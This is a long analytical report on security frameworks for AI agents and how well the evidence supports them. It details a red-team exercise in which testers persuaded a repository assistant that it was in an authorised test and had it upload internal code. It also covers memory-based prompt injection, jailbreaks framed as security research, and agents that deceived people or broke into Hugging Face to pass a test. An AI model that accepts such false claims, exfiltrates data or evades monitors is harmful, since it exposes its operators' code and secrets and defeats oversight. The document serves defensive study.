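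Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can operate exactly as it was trained and still create a hazard. Here the model could be following its training, the password could be valid, and the tool could be deleting what it was told to delete. The analyst would therefore look for a remedy outside the agent, such as requiring the tool to refuse to delete a database until a separate program confirms that it is a test copy.

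STPA covers omissions and poor feedback, which neither the chain nor the graph represents well. A causal threat graph could show that the agent can delete the live orders, but it has no natural way to represent the engineer's false belief about what the agent can reach. STPA also accounts for the order of events. An attack chain describes which stage usually follows another, whereas STPA identifies when a particular command is dangerous. For example, deleting a database may be routine after a successful backup but disastrous five minutes earlier.

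Barrett and colleagues cover only a simple control system in operation. They leave systems with several AI agents for later, so their framework does not yet cover cases like the July intrusion. Their example, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats, shows how to apply the method but not whether it finds more hazards than other methods do.

STPA can be used for security as well as safety, and it would identify the same harmful command if a hostile support ticket had caused the deletion. But unlike an engineer who makes an honest mistake, an attacker would study the new confirmation rule and look for a way round it, perhaps by getting the agent to relabel the live database as a test copy. A company that used STPA would therefore still need to consider its defences from an attacker's point of view, which is what Ee and colleagues value in ATT&CK.

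## Using attack stages to place defences

Defenders can use a stage model to review one of their company's systems, asking at each stage what would stop an attacker and what would reveal one. For example, in an exercise described by Help Net Security, Mandiant testers attacked a company's internal AI assistant. The assistant managed the company's code repositories, which store its software's source code, and its build pipelines, which automatically test the software and prepare it for release.

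The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They also gave it a personal access token, which works like a password, for an outside repository they controlled on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Because GitHub was an approved domain, the assistant was able to upload copies of sensitive internal repositories to the testers' account.

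### What the assistant can reach

The first step is an inventory, because companies often defend against the wrong threats. Mandiant describes an organisation whose leaders wanted to protect an application against model theft and training data poisoning. The organisation had neither a model nor training data, because the application only sent requests to another company's model. The flaws Mandiant found in such reviews were more ordinary, such as a chatbot that kept its history in the user's browser.

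Part of the repository assistant's inventory below comes from the exercise. The rest is an assumption about what such an assistant would normally have.

- Assets: the source code, any passwords and keys that developers have left in it, and the pipelines, through which an attacker could send altered software to customers.
- Entry points: employees' accounts, the files and comments the assistant reads, the software packages it downloads, and any saved settings or memory.
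- Permissions: reading repositories, uploading code, starting builds and connecting to GitHub.
- Effects: stolen code, stolen credentials and altered releases.

Attackers and testers have used several of these entry points. In another exercise, Mandiant's testers exploited an access flaw to save an instruction in a user's profile, and the agent emailed them private data every time that user logged in. Mandiant also investigated a real attack at a software company, where an intruder hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the intruder had poisoned. The intruder then stole access tokens and released a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread across about 100 internal repositories and copied out secrets and source code. The intruder also poisoned one of the company's own packages, which another employee later installed.

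### Two measures for each stage

Help Net Security does not describe how the testers reached the repository assistant, so the table assumes that an attacker has tricked an employee into giving up a login. This assumption is realistic. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* that his testers have repeatedly gained access by deceiving people and then used the company's authorised AI to carry out the rest of the attack, including the data theft.

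The seven stages follow this particular attack. The last one goes beyond the exercise and draws on the Shai-Hulud incident.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Preventive measure | Detective measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in | Uses the employee's password | Require a physical security key as well | Alert on a device the employee has never used |
| 2. Explore | Asks the assistant to list its tools and repositories | Show users only what they may already open | Alert on repeated questions about tools and permissions |
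| 3. Mislead | Claims that this is an authorised test | Accept permission for tests only from a record outside the conversation | Compare such claims with the security team's schedule |
| 4. Supply a credential | Gives the assistant an outside access token | Let tools use only credentials that the company issued | Scan messages for text in the format of a token |
| 5. Collect | Has the assistant copy internal repositories | Grant access to one repository at a time, for one task | Alert when a session copies unusually many |
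| 6. Send out | Has it upload the copies | Allow uploads only to the company's own accounts | Check upload destinations in a separate network record |
| 7. Spread | Uses passwords found in the code to reach other systems | Keep passwords out of code | Plant fake passwords and raise an alarm if anyone uses one |

Some of these measures are more reliable than others. At stage 3, training the assistant to be more suspicious would help only a little, because it cannot verify a user's claim to be authorised from inside the conversation, and criminals make the same claim. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an intruder who usually overcame the agents' reluctance by saying the work was an authorised exercise or security research.

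The rule at stage 6 would have stopped the upload regardless of the assistant's reasoning, provided the assistant had no other way to send data out. The company's existing rule approved GitHub's domain, where anyone can open an account, so it also allowed uploads to the testers' account. EchoLeak got past a similar rule by going through an approved Microsoft service. An ordinary network filter may be unable to distinguish between accounts on the same domain, because encryption hides everything in the address after the domain. The upload tool is a better place for the check because it has the full address.

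Detection at stages 5 and 6 works best if the company looks at them together, because copying a repository and uploading code are each normal for this assistant. Mandiant advises security teams to ask developers for records of the order in which an agent uses its tools, so they can notice illogical sequences, such as a database query immediately followed by a call to an outside service. Here the suspicious sequence is a copy of internal code followed by an upload to an unfamiliar account.

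### How much seven chances of detection are worth

All the numbers in this part are invented. Suppose that each of the seven detective measures has a 30% chance of noticing an intrusion, and that the chances are independent, so a miss at one stage makes a miss at the next no more likely. Each measure misses 70% of the time, and the intrusion goes undetected only if all seven miss it. The chance of catching it is therefore

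1 − 0.7^7 ≈ 92%

With measures at only three stages, the chance is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%.

An attacker can try again, however. The company with seven measures has a 0.918^5, or about 65%, chance of catching all of five independent attempts, which leaves about a 35% chance that at least one goes undetected. For the company with three measures, that chance is about 88%.

The assumption that the measures work independently is optimistic. Suppose that 20% of intrusions fall into a blind spot that all seven measures share. The measures still catch 92% of the other intrusions but none of those in the blind spot, so the overall chance of catching an intrusion falls to about 73%. Adding more measures with the same blind spot could not raise it above 80%.

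| | Seven measures | Three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching one intrusion | 92% | 66% |
| Chance that at least one of five goes undetected | 35% | 88% |
| Chance of catching one, with the blind spot | 73% | 53% |
| Chance that at least one of five goes undetected, with the blind spot | 79% | 96% |

The last row assumes that attackers fall into the blind spot by luck. One who knew about it would use it every time.

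In the repository case, all the measures would share a blind spot if each ignored traffic to approved domains. Data labels can create another. Kutscher has seen systems in which an attacker could relabel confidential data to get past software that blocks its release. If the alerts at stages 5 and 6 both relied on those labels, changing a label would defeat both. The company could reduce the overlap by using different sources of information, such as login records at stage 1, the assistant's tool calls at stage 5 and network traffic at stage 6.

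Improving one measure can catch more intrusions than adding several weak ones. If the company with three measures raised one measure's detection rate from 30% to 90%, it would catch 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1), or about 95% of intrusions, slightly more than the company with seven weak measures. A precise rule about upload destinations is a good candidate for this improvement because it depends on a fact that software can check.

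More measures also produce more false alarms, which someone has to review. If each measure wrongly flags 1% of legitimate sessions, again independently, three measures flag about 30 of every 1,000 legitimate sessions and seven flag about 68.

The seven chances also depend on the attacker going through all seven stages, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the discussion of stage order. An attacker who already knew the repositories' names could skip the exploration stage, reducing the company's chance of detection to 88%.

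### When the response is slower than the attack

An alert prevents harm only if somebody, or some program, acts on it in time:

D + R < H

D is the time from the start of the attack to the alert, R is the time from the alert until the company cuts off access, and H is the time from the start until the harm is done. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant finishes uploading the code ten minutes after the attacker logs in, and that an analyst needs 30 minutes to read an alert and suspend the account. Even if the alert came at login, the analyst would suspend the account 20 minutes after the upload finished. The company might therefore detect 92% of intrusions and still prevent none of the thefts carried out this way.

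The timing of the alert also matters. With the 30% measures, the first five stages give an 83% chance of an alert before any upload starts. The other 9 percentage points come from alerts while the code is being uploaded or after.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers incidents from 2025, describes criminal groups that break into a network and hand over access to a second group, in some cases in under 30 seconds. But the median time intruders spent in a network before being detected rose from 11 days to 14, mostly because of long espionage campaigns and North Korean IT workers. A company therefore has to prepare both for intruders who finish before an analyst opens the alert and for those who trigger no alert for weeks.

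The kind of response matters as well as its speed. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a six-hour password-stealing campaign, reported by Google, in which the attacker worked from the victim's own cloud servers. Blocking one address would have achieved little, because the traffic came from legitimate addresses and the agents switched between them without help. In the repository case, suspending the assistant's credentials would be more useful than blocking the attacker's computer, because the assistant does the copying.

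Harm can also happen faster than people can respond when there is no attacker. Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other services in under an hour, costing about $50,000. An automatic spending limit could have stopped it without anyone having to find the cause.

If the company automatically suspended the assistant after every alert, each of the 68 false alarms per 1,000 sessions would interrupt developers' work. It could instead reserve automatic suspension for clear violations, such as an upload to an unknown account, and send weaker signals to an analyst.

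A late response is still worthwhile. The company can't undo the theft of its code, but it can replace the passwords in the code and check recent builds for changes. The Trivy attack of March 2026 was possible because the victims of an earlier theft had left some stolen credentials in use.

### Where published guidance puts the effort

NVIDIA attaches four or five defences to each stage of its AI Kill Chain, including the loop, for a total of 27. Only three consist of monitoring. The rest mainly prevent an attack or limit its damage, for example by stripping revealing details from error messages at the recon stage or letting users see and delete stored memories at the persist stage.

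NVIDIA's worked example involves a poisoned forum post, and only some of its defences would help in the repository exercise. NVIDIA suggests filtering hidden characters out of public posts and having the model process outside text separately from internal documents. Neither would stop someone who types the false claim to the assistant directly. NVIDIA also suggests blocking requests to untrusted domains, but this would have allowed the upload to GitHub. Its advice on the last stage is more useful here. It recommends identifying the actions that can expose data, requiring a policy check or human approval before them, and giving each tool a narrow purpose.

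*Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (AARM) concentrates on the point just before an action runs, because many actions are irreversible and agents can take hundreds of actions a minute, so analysing logs afterwards is too late. A check at this point also works after an injection has got past every earlier defence. In terms of the inequality above, the harm cannot happen first because the software holds the action until it has decided.

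AARM allows the check to end in one of five decisions: allow the action, deny it, modify it, require stronger authorisation, or defer it until more information is available. Some actions are always forbidden, while for others the decision depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far.

Mandiant's exercise shows a problem with relying on that context. AARM compares the agent's actions with the user's request, but here the request itself was the attack. The "user" wanted the repositories copied to the testers' account, so this check might have allowed it. The company would need a fixed rule against sending internal code to outside accounts, or a way to defer the upload until the security team confirmed that the test existed. AARM also acknowledges that even perfect context checks fail if the agent has far too many permissions.

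Other guidance assigns defences to phases of the development lifecycle. RAND lists 15 families of controls and shows which of four phases (design, develop, deploy and operate) each applies to. Eleven of them, including access control, supply chain security and logging, apply to all four. The table is a useful warning against treating security as one team's job at one time, but it gives little help in choosing what to do first. To set priorities, RAND ranks the controls within each phase by how much risk they could reduce, using a weighted sum of threats from lists published by OWASP and BIML. It calls the ranking a starting point, because companies face different threats and already have different controls.

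Government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom use the same four phases in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), which co-wrote the guidance, announced it on 1 May. It contains more than 100 recommended practices, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026).

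Several of these practices would have applied to Mandiant's exercise. The agencies recommend refusing any cryptographic key that is not in a trusted registry. Extended to access tokens, this rule would have excluded the testers' token. The agencies also want a human to approve costly or risky actions, such as opening outgoing network connections. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against system logs, and they want to prevent agents from writing to those logs. This addresses part of the blind spot problem. They also suggest having redundant agents validate each other's work, but this may not help if all the agents run on the same model, because one false claim about an authorised test could deceive them all.

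All four sources recommend limits on access, and none relies on the model alone to recognise an attack. They differ more on human approval. NVIDIA and the government agencies recommend it for sensitive actions, while AARM warns that overloaded reviewers approve requests without reading them and that attackers can forge what an approval prompt displays. The agencies partly share this concern, noting that agents can outpace human monitoring. In the repository case, asking a person to approve every upload would probably lead to the careless approvals AARM describes. Asking only about uploads to accounts outside the company would produce few requests, each worth checking, as long as the prompt showed the actual destination.

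The operator still has to decide where to draw such lines. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval, and advise them to consider an action's likely impact and whether it is reversible. They do not say how many false alarms are tolerable or how quickly a team must respond. A company would have to measure its own detection rates and response times, for example by repeating Mandiant's exercise against its own assistant and timing how long its staff take to suspend it. The National Law Review article suggests that such guidance could help establish legal duties of care, so a company may later have to justify its choices.

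The agencies also raise the question of whether to deploy the assistant at all, which comes before any choice of stages. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They leave organisations to decide which tasks qualify, but tasks that let an assistant read a company's sensitive code and upload it elsewhere would be hard to include.

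## The evidence behind the frameworks

A company that chooses its defences with a stage model depends on whatever evidence supports the model. Publications on AI attacks often call that evidence "empirical" or "real-world", which could mean any of four claims:

1. Someone has observed the listed techniques.
2. Real attacks go through the stages as the model describes them.
3. Different analysts classify the same case in the same way.
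4. Defenders who use the framework do better than those who don't.

Each claim about a framework needs its own evidence. A framework could list attackers' techniques accurately without showing the order in which attackers use them, or whether defenders who consult the list suffer fewer losses. A checklist written without any research might still help defenders if it got them to look at something they had neglected.

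### Whether anyone has observed the techniques

ATT&CK has the strongest evidence for the first claim because it is based on observed intrusions. The maturity labels that ATLAS has used since September 2025 show where it relies on weaker evidence. MITRE labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. According to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026), users can now filter the ATLAS matrix by these labels.

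Of the first seven techniques and sub-techniques in version 2026.07 of the data file, one is labeled "realized", four "demonstrated" and two "feasible". These seven are a poor sample because they all concern an attacker's early research and gathering of materials, which victims seldom see. The labels also don't show how common a technique is, because one incident is enough for "realized".

The file's case studies give a better idea of the evidence behind the catalogue. MITRE labels 18 of the 68 as incidents and 50 as exercises. The table also groups them by what was attacked or misused. MITRE does not group them this way, and a few cases could go in a different row.

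| Main system involved | Incidents | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, such as malware classifiers and face recognition | 7 | 12 |
| Large language models and agents | 8 | 33 |
| Datasets, model files and AI infrastructure | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 50 |

Incidents make up more than a third of the cases in the first row but only a fifth of those in the second. The attacks that the newest frameworks are meant to describe therefore have the least evidence from real events.

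Few of the eight incidents in the second row resemble the attacks on agents in those frameworks. In two, criminals used stolen credentials to access other people's language models. In a third, according to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Two more involve malware that used a language model as a tool. One program received its orders through OpenAI's public interface, and the other, which Ukrainian authorities attribute to APT28, had a model write its commands. The sixth is a prototype program containing a prompt injection meant to fool AI malware scanners. The injection didn't work on the models that researchers tried.

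Only the last two cases affected agents or their tools. In July 2025, someone inserted code into Amazon's Q coding extension that would have started an agent with instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but a syntax error stopped the code from running. In the other case, an impostor published a tool that let agents send email through the Postmark service. After the tool passed 1,000 downloads a week, the impostor added a line that secretly copied every message to their own address. The theft worked, but it did not require deceiving the model.

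Text hidden in an email, web page or document did not take over a working agent in any of the 18 incidents, although this is the main attack in the five stage models for agents. Such attacks have probably happened in incidents that are not in the file. UNC6780 reportedly used prompt injection on coding assistants, and ATLAS has no case study of that campaign.

MITRE's use of the word "incident" also needs checking. It applies the word to a case at Clearview AI, a face recognition company, where an outside researcher found that anyone could register for access to the private source code. MITRE writes that adversaries "could have downloaded training data" and links this step to the technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, which it rates as realized. Other cases may support that rating, but this one shows only that adversaries had an opportunity to use the technique.

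Some exercises had real effects. A researcher published a poisoned add-on for the agent now called OpenClaw, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The add-on only warned them of the danger. MITRE reasonably calls this an exercise, but it is better evidence about users' behaviour than several of the incidents.

ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025 and has since added 35, but 27 of the new ones are exercises.

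### A study that maps threats to ATLAS

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger body of evidence to try to identify which techniques, weaknesses and development stages matter most. It collects 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm involving AI) and 55 from research papers. It also examines 854 machine-learning code repositories for known vulnerabilities.

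Researchers used a system built on ChatGPT-4o to search more than 300 papers and extract the attackers' techniques, the weaknesses exploited and the development stages affected. They then combined the results in a graph that connects threats with vulnerabilities, software and stages, so that a developer could trace, for example, which libraries expose the training stage.

Several reported threats were missing from ATLAS, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and leakage of memorised training data. In a newer reported method, an attacker repeatedly asks a model to choose between two prompts and uses the answers to improve a jailbreak. In the code repositories, by contrast, the most frequent problems were ordinary ones, such as denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its reserved space can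 hold.

The study helps find gaps in ATLAS, but it does little to show what attackers usually do. More than half of its threats come from the research literature. The abstract calls the 26 cases from ATLAS "real-world incidents", but even in July 2026 ATLAS had only 18 cases labelled as incidents, so some of the 26 must be exercises. ATLAS also overlaps with the AI Incident Database. MITRE's entries on Tay and on the theft of access to language models both link to that database's records of the same events, so agreement between the two is not always independent confirmation.

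The findings on development stages are hard to use because the abstract and introduction differ. The abstract says the dominant techniques mostly affect pretraining and inference (the use of a trained model), while the introduction lists testing, inference, training and data collection as the most targeted stages, which is nearly every stage. The introduction also gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, which is a different design used mainly for images. This may be a slip, but it is a reason to check the classifications by hand before relying on counts of which models attackers target.

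Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite an analysis of 500 attacks from what they call the MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset. In that analysis, 53.6% of the attacks targeted weaknesses in models. The 500 attacks can't all be ATLAS case studies, since there are only 68 of those. Readers would need to know what the 500 records are and who collected them before drawing conclusions from the percentage.

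### Whether attacks go through the stages

Researchers can also use the ATLAS file to examine the order of steps within an attack. For each case, it lists the steps, labels each with a technique and a tactic, and records which step leads to which.

In ShadowRay, one of the more serious incidents, attackers spent at least seven months exploiting internet-exposed installations of Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many computers. The table shows the seven steps in MITRE's entry with the evidence it gives for each.

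| Step | Tactic | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the internet for Ray installations | Reconnaissance | No direct evidence in the entry |
| Run programs through the open interface | Initial Access | Active exploitation of exposed installations |
| Gather models and data | Collection | Several organisations' working systems on the exposed computers |
| Gather passwords and keys | Credential Access | Keys for cloud, payment and AI services stored there |
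| Send the material out | Exfiltration | Programs that give an outsider remote control |
| Replace the victim's models | Initial Access | No direct evidence in the entry |
| Cost the victim money | Impact | Programs mining cryptocurrency |

The entry describes all seven steps as things that attackers can or could do, and adds the observations as support. Initial Access appears twice, which would make this a good example of an attack that loops back, but the entry describes the second occurrence only as something that stolen credentials "could allow". The sequence is a plausible reconstruction of several attackers' behaviour, but it can't establish that any one of them took the seven steps in this order.

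Other incidents are better documented but much shorter. A man who defrauded California's unemployment system of at least $3.4 million photographed himself in wigs and submitted forged licences with matching selfies. His case has three steps, which fall under AI Model Access, Initial Access and Impact. It is good evidence that a lucrative attack can succeed without most of the 16 tactics.

Using the file this way is also circular. Whoever writes an entry has to describe each step with an existing ATLAS tactic, so the entry can't easily reveal a missing stage. The same problem affects the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues coded with the stages of their own promptware model. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is less circular, because the researchers used somebody else's categories and reported behaviour that did not fit them. A fairer test would start with a plain, minute-by-minute account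 of what happened, and people who did not design the model would then decide whether its stages fit.

### Whether analysts agree

If two analysts put the same event in different stages, a count of attacks by stage partly measures who did the counting. Researchers often test this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the analysts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two analysts agree on 70 of 100 incidents and chance alone would produce 40 agreements. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters for attack stages because some are very common. If both analysts put 80% of incidents under Initial Access, they would be expected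 to agree on at least 64% of incidents by chance.

MITRE's file can't supply this number because it contains only one reading of each case, but it does allow a rough check on whether similar cases get similar labels. Two research teams found ways to get malicious material past security products that use AI, one past Cylance's malware detector and the other past Proofpoint's email filter. MITRE gives both cases the same technique, evading an AI model, but puts it under Defense Evasion for Cylance and Impact for Proofpoint. An analyst who searched under Defense Evasion for every example of evading security software would miss the Proofpoint case. The labels are more consistent for face recognition, where MITRE puts both the California fraud and a similar fraud against a Shanghai tax office under Initial Access.

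Development stages can be just as ambiguous. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a collection of weaknesses in AI systems, has a report on a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The model's rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country. AVID files the problem under deployment, where users encountered it. Someone who wanted to fix it might have chosen data preparation or model development, because this kind of bias normally comes from training. Both answers are defensible, so analysts would need instructions on whether to record the stage where a problem begins or the stage where it appears.

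Missing labels are another obstacle. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database reliably records basic facts such as the date and the organisation involved. The optional fields, including the attacker's intent and the stage of development, are filled in inconsistently, and most reports have none of them. Attack frameworks could copy a feature of Goals, Methods, and Failures, one of the classification schemes used there. It lets annotators record their confidence and cite the passage that supports their choice, so a second person can see why they disagree.

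Automatic classification can also be unreliable. Foundjem and colleagues classified papers with ChatGPT-4o at a temperature of 0.4, which leaves some randomness in its answers, so the same paper could receive different labels on different runs. Even if the labels were the same on every run, they could still be wrong.

### Whether the frameworks help defenders

The fourth claim matters most to a company and is the hardest to establish. Lockheed Martin's analysts stopped three emails in 2009 using ideas that became the Cyber Kill Chain, but nobody knows what they would have done without those ideas. The 2020 survey on ATT&CK measured companies' opinions, and companies may like a framework that makes no difference to their results.

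ATLAS includes recommended defences, called mitigations. In July 2026 MITRE added one that advises limiting how much computing time, money and repetition an AI task can use. The advice is sensible, but the entry cites only an OWASP list of risks and gives no measurement of how often such limits prevent harm. Even a measurement like that would show the value of the limits rather than of the framework that lists them.

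Comparing companies before and after they adopted a framework could easily mislead. A company that adopts ATLAS has probably just decided to take AI security seriously, and may also hire staff and buy monitoring software that year. It might also record more attacks afterwards because it has started looking for them.

A controlled trial could separate these effects. Researchers might give 20 security teams ATLAS and another 20 an ordinary checklist of similar length, then attack identical test systems and measure how many attacks each team stopped and how many false alarms it raised. The second group needs a checklist because any list may help tired people remember things. The researchers would also have to choose the attacks without consulting ATLAS, because otherwise the first group would have read about the test attacks in advance.

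Bollinger and colleagues used a less resource-intensive method for their framework for detecting loss of control. They interviewed 14 practitioners and rated 12 observable signs by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal. The interviews did more than confirm the researchers' existing views. Experts considered timing an unreliable sign, and continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up received a low rating because it is easily mimicked. They had more confidence in signs such as an agent doing far more than its task requires. These judgements are a good basis for choosing what to test, but a "high" detection value in the resulting table is not a measured detection rate.

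### Who reports attacks

The evidence for all four claims also depends on who decides to publish. Seventeen of the 18 incidents in ATLAS have a named reporter. Eight of the reporters are companies that sell security products, and six are organisations whose own product or service was attacked or abused. Only one, Ukraine's computer emergency team, is a government body. Security companies have a reason to publicise threats that their products address, while victims may prefer to say nothing unless customers or regulators would find out anyway. Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks on AI systems go unreported.

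Exercises have a different bias, because researchers choose targets that interest them and seldom publish failed attacks. Four of the 50 exercises in ATLAS concern OpenClaw and took place within ten days in early 2026, when it was new and popular. Another five come from one blog, Embrace the Red. Many entries on a product may mean that it is unsafe, or that several good researchers happened to study it at the same time.

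The conditions of an exercise may also be unusual. In one exercise, the security company Zenity attacked a customer service agent it had built itself, modelled on one at McKinsey. In another, the attack depended on the user giving the coding assistant Cursor permission to run the malicious command. But the attacker in an exercise can explain every step, whereas investigators of a real break-in have to infer the steps from whatever logs survive.

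Company records also have gaps. Anthropic's data covers only the 832 accounts it caught, so it may overrepresent careless attackers, and it excludes anyone who ran a model on their own computers.

Press coverage distorts the counts further. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a tracker that in March 2026 found 5,499 reports in the AI Incident Database, covering 1,366 distinct incidents, or about four reports each. Counting reports would mostly measure what journalists found interesting. Many of the incidents, such as an autonomous car killing a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error, were not attacks.

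### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which tries to look beyond companies' own disclosures. It collects logs of conversations with AI systems that users have shared publicly, and searches them for scheming, deception and similar behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues write that it has documented hundreds of real-world incidents. They rate this kind of monitoring as highly feasible and highly revealing, partly because it needs no cooperation from AI companies. Their assessment is not fully independent, since a member of the Centre was their expert adviser.

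The method can catch behaviour that no laboratory test anticipated, in products people actually use. Its main limit is that people share conversations because something odd happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deceives its user in 1,000 of a million conversations, and that users publish 5% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. The published logs would contain 50 deceptive conversations and 999 ordinary ones, so deception would appear in 4.8% of them, 48 times its true rate of 0.1%.

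Trends are also hard to interpret. If users became twice as likely to post a deceptive conversation, perhaps after a news story about one, the number of published cases would double even if the model had not changed. More people using agents would have a similar effect. To estimate a rate, the Observatory would need to know the total number of conversations, which only the AI companies have, and how users decide what to post.

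A user who shares a log may also have left out the instruction that caused the strange behaviour, or invented the exchange. Even a complete conversation may not show what an agent did on a computer. If an agent says it deleted a file, an investigator needs the computer's own records to check whether the file is gone.

Such logs are therefore best for finding kinds of behaviour worth testing properly. They can help with the first of the four claims, and might help with the third if several people classified the same conversations independently. They show little about the order of steps in an attack that takes place mostly outside the conversation.

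### What changed after June 2026

In their paper of 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that their frameworks "have not been validated against real-world incidents, because none have been confirmed." They describe the hundreds of incidents the Observatory found as precursor behaviours, such as deception, which fall short of a confirmed loss of control.

The Hugging Face intrusion began less than three weeks later and gave researchers a confirmed case with records from both sides. But OpenAI could still end the test, so researchers would have to decide whether the case counts as loss of control before using it to validate a framework.

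In hindsight, the three kinds of monitoring that Bollinger and colleagues gave the highest priority would have had mixed results in this case. Conversations shared by users would have revealed nothing, because the agents were working in an internal test with no public users. Monitoring for unexpected outside connections fits much better, since the agents were supposed to have no internet access. But the most promising version of this method watches traffic to the cloud companies that run AI models. These agents were running on their own developer's systems, so an outsider watching that traffic might have seen nothing unusual. The third method compares what an agent tells its operator with what it does, which OpenAI could have done but the public could not.

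The experts' favourite warning sign, great sophistication in pursuit of a trivial objective, has a similar problem. It fits the case of hundreds of agents breaking into a company to pass a test, but analysts at Hugging Face could see only the sophistication. Nobody could recognise the mismatch until the two companies shared what they knew.

This exercise is also too easy, because anyone doing it already knows what happened. Researchers can nearly always fit one famous case into a framework they designed. To validate the list of signs, they would have to fix it in advance and give analysts the logs of many agents, most of them harmless, without saying which had misbehaved. The July intrusion could supply some of those logs, but one case can't show how often the signs would miss an intrusion or raise a false alarm. It also gives little reason to expect analysts to agree, since OpenAI and METR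 gave different weight to the agents' motives even with access to the agents' recorded reasoning.

MITRE has been slower to add attacks with no human behind them to its catalogues than attacks directed by a person. Version 2026.07 of ATLAS, whose newest entries date from 31 July, has no case study of the Hugging Face intrusion. The Mexican breach that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October is evidence of how a human attacker can use AI as a tool, not of how AI acts on its own.
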